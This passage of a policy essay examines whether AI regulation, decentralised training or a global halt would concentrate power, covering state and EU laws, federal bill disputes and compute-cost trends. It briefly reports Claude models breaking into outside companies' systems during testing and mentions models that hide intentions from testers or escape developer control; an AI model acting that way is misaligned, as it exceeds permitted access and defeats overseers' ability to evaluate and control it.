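Checking the work is a deeper problem. Anyone can verify a miner's guess by computing one hash, but no comparably easy test shows whether an answer is good or whether somebody trained a model honestly. For Covenant-72B, validators tested whether each participant's update made the model better at predicting text. This seems sensible, but it makes participants depend on whoever runs the tests.

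Bittensor has also relied on a central authority in an emergency. In July 2024, after thieves stole about $8 million worth of tokens, the foundation behind the network halted ordinary transactions. A government could order the foundation to do the same.

Other networks, such as Akash and Render, let people rent out spare graphics cards for tokens. These markets work for small jobs, but they don't remove the advantage of having thousands of chips in one building. No network has yet produced a frontier model that its users own and train together. Meanwhile, Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share* (2026) reports that large mining firms are moving into AI data centres because they expect higher profits there.

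### Buterin's proposals

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, is enthusiastic about some combinations of crypto and AI and wary of others. In his 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, he was most confident about AI programs trading in markets, which they already did. He thought they could also make prediction markets work on questions too small for human experts to spend time on, and could warn people about fraudulent payments before they signed them.

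He was much more cautious about letting a model make a network's decisions, for example by judging disputes. If the model is public, an attacker can practise on a private copy until a trick works. If it is secret, users have to trust its owner, which they were using crypto to avoid. Cryptographic proofs can show that the owner ran the promised model while keeping its weights secret, but they add a lot of computation, and an honestly run model can still be fooled.

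In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin set out a broader programme, d/acc, which would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without putting a protector in charge of them, such as better vaccines, secure hardware and privacy tools. This distinction seems more useful than Thiel's sorting of whole technologies into libertarian and communist ones, since AI would appear on both sides. It is still hard to apply, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, attacker or defender.

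In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggested an emergency brake on AI in case rules on legal liability proved too weak. Manufacturers would build industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Every chip would need the same signatures, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's data centres and leave another's running. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

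Any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere, but none could direct what people did with it. That is a lot of power, though much less than a world state would have, and no one would have to read private messages or inspect home computers. Nobody has built the system. Chips already in use lack the lock, and a government might find a way to remove it from chips on its own territory. Although the plan is inspired by decentralised technology, it also depends on chipmaking being highly centralised, because the few companies that make advanced chips would have to cooperate.

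Thiel's contrast is most accurate about what the two technologies need in order to work, and least accurate about who runs them.

| | Bitcoin | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | More machines add security but don't improve the product. Two or three pools assemble most blocks. | More machines make a better model. A handful of developers build the frontier ones. |
| Access | Anyone can send a payment without permission, but many people rely on exchanges that can refuse them. | Developers can cut off users of closed models. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight one. |
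| Ownership | Whoever holds the key controls the coins. For many users, that is an exchange. | Developers own the closed models, and a few companies own most of the chips. |
| Ease of suppression | One country can drive out large miners, but others can keep the network going. | Large training sites are hard to hide. Copies of open-weight models are almost impossible to recall. |

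## Do national AI laws concentrate power?

Most AI laws are far milder than an international halt or Buterin's weekly signatures. They could still concentrate power in the state, if officials decide who may build AI, or in the largest companies, if only those companies can afford to comply or have much influence over the rules.

The effect of compliance costs is easy to calculate. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork.

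| Developer's annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $45 billion (roughly Anthropic's reported rate in May 2026) | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% |

Complying with an AI law adds to a developer's fixed costs, F in the formula F/q + c. An extra $5 million would make little difference to a frontier company that spends billions of dollars on research, but it would probably force the smallest developer to close or sell itself to a bigger rival. Compliance therefore matters more behind the frontier, where newcomers could otherwise compete. Legislators can spare those newcomers by exempting small developers, so the effect on competition depends heavily on where they set the threshold.

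### Capture in other industries

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries often want regulation because the state can keep competitors out. Companies also have far more to gain or lose from a rule than any one voter does, so they put more effort into shaping it.

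A body that licensed frontier AI would have power over entry similar to what the Civil Aeronautics Board had over American airlines. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed the board's permission to fly most routes between states, and the board admitted no new major carriers in that time. After Congress ended the board's control over routes, new airlines soon entered, though many later failed or merged with bigger ones.

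Laws that don't require licences can also favour big companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites as the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2018. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised concentration among those remaining by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

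Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. This helps the biggest companies, but it doesn't keep anyone out of the market, and it leaves the state with less power. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture therefore needs to say whether the rule is too hard on small companies or too easy on large ones.

### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early argument that AI safety rules would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licensing for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

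Howard argues that an AI model, like a computer or a pen, has too many uses for anyone to guarantee that it is harmless. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore stop the public from having the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people at the company that made the model still have all of it, and can study, alter and use it without restrictions. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them. Other people will then try to steal the model, or to get a job at the company or on the licensing board, which would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

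The imbalance could be worse than Howard expected. In 2023 he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train its own model. A frontier research programme now costs billions, which fewer of them could afford. But much of the imbalance has appeared without licensing. Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Konwinski complains that when Anthropic quietly gave suspected competitors worse answers, it assumed the decision was its own to make. Even without a law, somebody controls access to the best models, and voters have no say in who that is.

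Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development, because a model can't harm anyone until somebody runs it. Rules could require safety checks before anyone connects AI to a power grid, for example, and laboratories could secure the equipment that a terrorist would need to make a virus. These measures are sensible and would intrude on fewer people than restrictions on computers. But Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during Anthropic's testing, so rules that apply only once a product is on sale start too late. Rules on use are also hard to enforce against somebody who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

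### Which companies does a rule slow down?

Quintin Pope shares Howard's fear of centralised AI but thinks the effect of regulation depends on its design. In his view, a pause that applied equally to all the leading laboratories would let others catch up, while one that applied to only half of them would let the other half pull further ahead.

Suppose four laboratories are equally advanced and a fifth is six months behind. If a law stops all four for six months, the fifth catches up and there are five leaders. If it stops only two, the other two gain a six-month lead and there are two leaders. In practice, followers would catch up more slowly, because they learn partly from the leaders' latest models.

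A national law can bind only some of the world's developers. A year-long pause in the United States alone would give Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are a few months behind, time to catch up and perhaps overtake. Power would be less concentrated in American companies, but some of it would move to companies that depend on the Chinese state. Pope expected countries behind the frontier to regulate less strictly and thought regulation might therefore reduce concentration on average, but named China as the exception to worry about.

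### What the laws do

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws that cover frontier developers.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the state gains | Main checks on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General has to sue to collect a fine. Only legislators can change who is covered. |
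| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers | Similar documents, and a new office that can write and enforce rules | Courts can review the office's rules, and legislators can amend its powers. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nearly the same developers | Similar documents, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Courts and legislators, as in the other two states |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and many users of AI in sensitive areas | The European Commission can test a model, order its withdrawal and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce fines. The European Parliament and member governments can amend the law. |

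California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives officials very little discretion. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety plans, but no official approves the plans or can stop a training run. A developer can still release an open-weight model if it publishes a short report first, so Howard's argument doesn't apply to this law. The law's obvious weakness is that a company can avoid breaking its promises by making vague ones. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for the biggest companies. At its May 2026 rate, Anthropic took in that much about every twelve minutes.

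The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold exempts nearly everyone who might decentralise AI. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that compute, and training Covenant-72B over the internet took about a two-hundredth. The exemption protects small developers, but it also covers some highly capable models. California's legislators accepted this for now, writing that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day and that another law might then be needed.

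New York's AI law gives officials more discretion than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that both states require the same safety plans and transparency reports. But New York's amended act grants its Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore add duties that legislators never voted for. It shares enforcement with the Attorney General, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains, and developers don't need its permission to train a model.

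Illinois relies more on private inspectors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General both receive reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours in most cases and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Sending reports to two offices makes it harder for either to conceal one. But an auditor that depends on a few rich clients has a reason not to upset them.

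The EU goes much further than California. Its threshold for the strictest duties is a tenth of California's, and small companies that cross it get no exemption based on revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts the EU's requirement that developers disclose information to regulators with California's requirement that they disclose it to the public. The European Commission can withdraw a model from a market of about 450 million people, which is concentrated power. However, it has to give reasons that a court can examine, and it can't stop a company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

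### Who shaped the state laws?

California's law is much weaker than its supporters first wanted. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have created a Board of Frontier Models. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions made to opponents of the later bill. Legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

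The last two changes reduced the state's discretion and spared mid-sized companies, so they made the law less likely to concentrate power. The others mostly helped the largest developers escape scrutiny. Anthropic supported the bill, but several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments, so it is hard to say the whole industry wanted the law.

Something similar happened in New York. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after technology companies lobbied against it. The act still included yearly independent audits in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the amended version the following March, and by July Levi and colleagues were describing the audit as the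 duty that set Illinois apart, which suggests that the amendments had removed it from New York's act.

OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI might support these laws because they keep rivals out or because they require little that it doesn't already do. The second explanation fits better, because large developers were already publishing safety plans before California required them, and the states exempt most of the companies that a barrier to entry would hurt.

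### The dispute over a federal law

The proposals before Congress in late 2026 would give the government more power than the state laws do, but they differ over who could stop a dangerous model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's plan with a framework from Anthropic. An evaluator couldn't block a release under OpenAI's plan, while the government could block or reverse one under Anthropic's framework, somewhat as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

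In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

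Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was much too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. The government would have had to convince a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

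David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar, attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, and Sacks predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point, because 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10 million at Barnett's 2023 price and will keep getting cheaper. A fixed threshold therefore covers smaller companies every year unless legislators raise it.

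Both criticisms could be right. A law that covered many startups but almost never stopped a release would impose costs on small companies while barely restraining the leading ones, a bad outcome for anyone worried about corporate power.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made broader proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already imposes a similar 14-day wait on itself. Amodei did not propose a general pause.

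Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Resident evaluators would be a much bigger burden for a laboratory with fifty employees than for Anthropic, and Anthropic could help define what counts as a good risk assessment. The waiting period would have the opposite effect, because it mainly slows whoever has the strongest model. If a leader had to wait 90 days, a rival three months behind could catch up. By Pope's reasoning, such a rule disperses power, provided it binds all the leaders.

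Sacks is right that a company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule a public service. Timothy Noah makes a similar point from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). He thinks Trump is foolish to deny the need for regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Sacks has interests too, since venture capitalists profit when startups avoid regulation. Asking which companies each clause would slow down is more useful than comparing the interests of its supporters and critics.

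Critics of state power worry that an agency able to block training could ask for something in return for permission, which is a better reason for concern than regulatory capture. The Pentagon has already blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and an official who could stop its next training run could make a much stronger threat.

Pope's advice would reduce this danger. He would let an approval panel consider only narrowly defined safety risks, using objective measurements where possible, with outside oversight and a right of appeal. He worried about a panel that could reject any use of AI it disliked, partly because political groups would compete to control it. He also thought the panel would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved the safety problem, since it would then lose its purpose.

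Anthropic's leaked draft followed part of this advice by setting a narrow standard and involving a court. Safety advocates disliked both features. A court may take weeks to decide, but a model can't be recalled once its weights have been public for an hour. A blocking order that took effect immediately but lapsed after ten days unless a judge renewed it would answer much of both objections. The judge would still need technical experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency, and there may be few of them.

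Congress also has to decide whether its law will replace state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national rule is cheaper for small companies to follow, but it gives lobbyists only one set of officials to win over. Parekh thinks a minimum is more likely once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

### Laws that disperse power

Some measures give more people the means to resist both companies and officials. Public disclosure is the mildest of these. Journalists, rival companies and voters can read the reports that California requires developers to publish, and may notice something the state missed or preferred to ignore. But developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the state keeps reports of serious incidents confidential, releasing only an anonymised yearly summary.

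Liability gives courts a role without creating a licensing body. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers liability to an approval system, and notes that Europe's new strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Many judges decide these cases, so no single official controls the industry.

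However, liability works badly for catastrophes. A startup with $20 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters Google. Making every developer buy insurance would fix that but would add another fixed cost. If developers had to pay for any damage anyone did with their models, publishing weights would be too risky for almost everybody, which would effectively ban open models. Europe's rules partly avoid this by exempting free, open-source software that people supply outside a business.

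Whistleblower protection matters because AI may reduce the number of people who have to cooperate in an abuse of power. California forbids developers to punish employees who report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General or the federal government. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously and update them monthly on the investigation. These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who happened to find a problem would have to rely on weaker general laws.

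Competition authorities can limit concentration directly by blocking a merger between two frontier developers or an exclusive deal between a developer and a cloud company. They can't make training cheap, so they are more likely to prevent further concentration than to create many new competitors. Competition law may also hinder safety, because an agreement among rivals to slow AI development can look like an agreement to limit supply. Congress could permit such agreements, but it would then need to ensure that companies didn't use them to fix prices.

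California's law also includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would give researchers cheaper access to chips. The plan first needs money from the state budget, and the law provides only for a committee to design the cluster.

None of these measures does much about the state's own use of AI. Gyges, a writer on AI policy, argues that governments should need explicit legislation before using AI for surveillance or social control, and that the law should limit when soldiers and police may deploy weapons that kill without a human decision. In *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, Gyges cites the EU AI Act as a reasonable model, since it bans social scoring by governments and live facial recognition in public. The second ban has exceptions for police, such as searches for missing people and terrorists, and the act doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

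California's SB 53 restrains companies but not the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. So if a company helped a federal agency read Americans' messages, and the agency had legal authority to read them, the law's protection for people who report catastrophic risks would not cover an employee who objected.

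## Why would halting AI be thought to need a global police state?

State AI laws like those in California and Illinois let companies keep building more capable models, whereas a halt would forbid this everywhere. The argument that a halt needs a global police state has six premises.

1. A halt fails if any country or company able to build advanced AI stays outside it.
2. Whoever breaks the halt stands to gain enormously.
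3. Training gets cheaper every year, until small groups can do it.
4. Keeping it expensive means restricting research, including what people may publish.
5. Only pervasive monitoring under a world authority could keep this up for decades.
6. People might never be able to remove such an authority.

The first five claims, if true, show that a long halt needs a police state. The sixth is a reason to reject a police state even if AI is dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument, Matthew Barnett applied it to AI, and Thiel predicts that frightened people will ask for a police state themselves.

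### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy fails because, if the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed students wonder why and some of them work it out. Confiscating all the glass and batteries is impossible. Even in the optimistic version, governments fall back on paid informants, police raids and continuous monitoring.

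Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million would do this, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

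Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" to show what stopping all of them might take. Everyone has to wear this device, which has cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of the world's output.

Bostrom's surveillance tag is a thought experiment. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and does not say whether such protection would be worth its dangers. He also warns that if a world government were captured, political progress could end permanently. As one safeguard, he suggests a system that works only if several independent parties give permission, similar to the three signatures in Buterin's plan for AI chips.

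Bostrom also thinks restricting access to materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Advanced AI chips are not, so his reasoning supports watching everybody only if premise 3 is right and dangerous training becomes possible on ordinary computers. In that case AI could be worse than the easy bomb, because it could cause a disaster that nobody intended. A hobbyist might train a catastrophic model believing it was safe.

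### Barnett and Belrose

Matthew Barnett argues that enforcing a ban on advanced AI would probably take a world government, and that creating one might mean war with the countries that refused to join. He compares the problem to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they need a high minimum tax on capital, yet havens persist because each one gains by attracting other countries' money. A country that built advanced AI during a ban could gain far more, since AI can do work that now requires people. Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

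Barnett also uses an estimate, based on the human brain, that 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. A brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence can fit in a small device, though this doesn't show how or when anyone could build one. Barnett believes that better training methods come mostly from small experiments and ideas that researchers post online. To stop these improvements, governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech.

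Barnett also explains how a short pause could become a long one. If developers had to prove that a model was safe before the ban could end, they might never manage it, because a deceptive model could hide its intentions from testers. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so ending the ban would cause a sudden jump in capability, which would be larger with every year of waiting. Belrose calculated that chips would offer 16 times as much computing per dollar after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite ban between 10% and 50%.

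Belrose expected any real pause to leave some countries out. Researchers who cared least about safety would move there, and the pausing countries would be tempted to attack before their rivals got too far ahead. A global body strong enough to prevent this would make permanent tyranny more likely. These two objections rule out every pause only if none could be both strong enough to work and limited enough to be safe, which has to be shown.

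### Thiel's prediction

Thiel's argument is more about politics than the price of computing. In the second half of his interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two early twentieth-century stories in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world, neither of which convincingly explains why people submit to him. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. A would-be ruler could talk constantly about Armageddon and then offer peace and safety. People who believed the alternative was the end of the world would give up far more for safety than anyone would have in 1750.

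In the first half of the Hoover Institution interview *Apocalypse Now*, he said there was some truth in the fears about nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI weapons. He wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list because nobody could reverse it. In the second half, he ranked it well above the other dangers because no one was worried about it. Lack of concern about a risk is a good reason to study it, but isn't evidence that the risk is larger.

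Thiel went further in four lectures in 2025, which Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes from recordings. He said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, as "legionnaires" who argue for world government to stop science. This nearly reverses Bostrom's argument, which was that surveillance and global governance could make it safe to *continue* developing technology.

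Thiel also pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of the system that already exist. These are his best evidence that limited controls can accumulate without anybody deciding to build a world state. But the world still has nearly 200 governments, and several of them ignore the sanctions.

Thiel makes his case against AI regulation in his lectures and interviews. Lichtenberg reads his 2026 First Things essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, as an attack on AI treaties and moratoriums, but the essay is about Pope Benedict XVI's belief that he was living in the end times. It mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear, and makes no argument about regulating it.

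Leaving aside the theology, he predicts that fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world state. The Cold War casts doubt on this prediction. As Bostrom notes, both superpowers lived for decades with the danger of nuclear annihilation and managed only limited disarmament. If that much fear didn't make them give up their bombs, fear of AI seems unlikely to make them give up their independence. And if governments did become frightened enough to do that, they would presumably sign a treaty first, since it would require them to give up less.

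The prediction is more plausible after a sudden disaster, when one superpower might impose order on everyone else. Bostrom accepts that this could, in theory, stabilise the world. Thiel seems to have something similar in mind when he calls the United States the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the power that holds the Antichrist back.

### Would countries cheat?

People who favour a halt accept most of premise 1. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a halt. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.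 If China stopped too, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

But a country's refusal to join a ban matters only if it can build advanced AI. A country can become a tax haven with little more than new laws and some lawyers, whereas an AI haven needs many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Barnett's comparison with tax havens therefore exaggerates how many countries could defy a ban at today's costs. Sanctions and export controls might contain those that could, and neither requires a world government.

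Premise 2 leaves out the possibility that a government tempted to cheat may also fear the result. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence has a probability p of going catastrophically wrong, with a loss L, and would otherwise bring a gain G. Going ahead looks worthwhile on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the government should hold back whenever it puts the risk above 10%. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction at around that level.

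A government has less reason to halt if it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. It will then face most of the danger whatever it does, so holding back would forfeit the benefits of AI and add little safety. Fear of AI gives governments a reason to halt only when each can see that the others have stopped. Inspection is therefore essential, but it doesn't follow that a single authority has to rule both the inspectors and the inspected.

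Some parties are also less afraid than others, and a halt depends on the least afraid. Suppose each party able to build superintelligence has an independent 1% chance of breaking the halt each year, and nobody can stop one that tries.

| Parties able to build it | Chance that all hold back for 3 years | Chance that all hold back for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 22% |
| 100 | 5% | Practically zero |

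The 1% figure is invented, and enforcement would improve all of these odds. Still, a halt that only a few governments could break is very different from one that a hundred organisations could break, and how long the halt lasts matters nearly as much as how many parties could break it. The case for a police state therefore depends mainly on how quickly the number of capable parties grows.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

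Chips get cheaper, and better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. Barnett says the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He imagines an international ban that raises the price by 1,000%, to eleven times what it was. At the historical rate, the price would return to its original level after about three and a half halvings (2^3.46 = 11), or 7 to 10 years. Belrose's figure for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021 is a halving every two and a half years, the middle of Barnett's range.

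At that rate, better chips reduce the cost of training by about 24% a year. Better training methods reduce it much more. Barnett used an estimate from image recognition that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. If it falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² after 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100.

After that hundredfold drop, developing the capability would no longer require a data centre. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people own as many as 16 H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to perform 10²².

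Most newer estimates are higher than Barnett's. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about tenfold, from individual results ranging from twofold to 400-fold, but calls its method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, but takes this from a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points to a lower rate, which Epoch AI calculates as 2.2-fold a year.

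The last column below covers a harder case, in which training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. It shows how long it would be before 16 H100s could train such a model in a year.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Years for 10²⁷ FLOP to fit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 5.7 | 11 |
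| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6–6.6 | 5–12 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.0 | 4 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.1 | 2 |

Nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic model would need. If it would need 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, the threefold rate adds 4.2 years to the last column.

So premise 3 looks stronger than it did in 2023, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who want a halt, accept it too. They write that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. At a rate of threefold a year, inspectors who began with a limit of 16 H100s would have to lower it to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

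### Would a ban slow the decline?

All these rates come from a period when companies were spending more on training every year. A halt would end that growth in spending, and probably some of the progress with it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares older and newer training methods at different scales. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the pattern to 10²³ FLOP gives a total saving of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If the same methods save more as training runs grow, a rule limiting the size of runs would also limit the savings, and enforcing it would not require reading researchers' email.

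Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports this. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. That contradicts Barnett's belief that small experiments drive most progress.

Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains much of the rest. Part of that is distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. During a halt there would be no new, stronger teachers, so distillation could only spread what existing models can do. The same doubt applies to MIRI's sixtyfold estimate, which measures how easily followers match a level someone has already reached. Developers also spend billions of dollars on data, and would have much less reason to if they couldn't sell the resulting models.

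If a ban reduced the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the eight years in the table would become 21. That might be too hopeful, because the Chicago review is an early result and the 20,000-fold figure comes from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred thousand times smaller than the runs it describes. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A ban would very likely slow the decline, but it would be reckless to rely on a particular number.

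### Research and speech

Scher and colleagues' treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to check, rather than rely on a slowdown. One reason is that progress sometimes comes in leaps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such leap, or a wholly different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could come with little warning.

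Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped to draft the treaty, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Closing Window* (2026). He thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. Both sides therefore accept premise 4 too. Matthew Barnett thinks controlling research is a large part of what would create the police state, but the MIRI researchers see it as the way to avoid one, because nobody has to inspect home computers if the methods stop improving.

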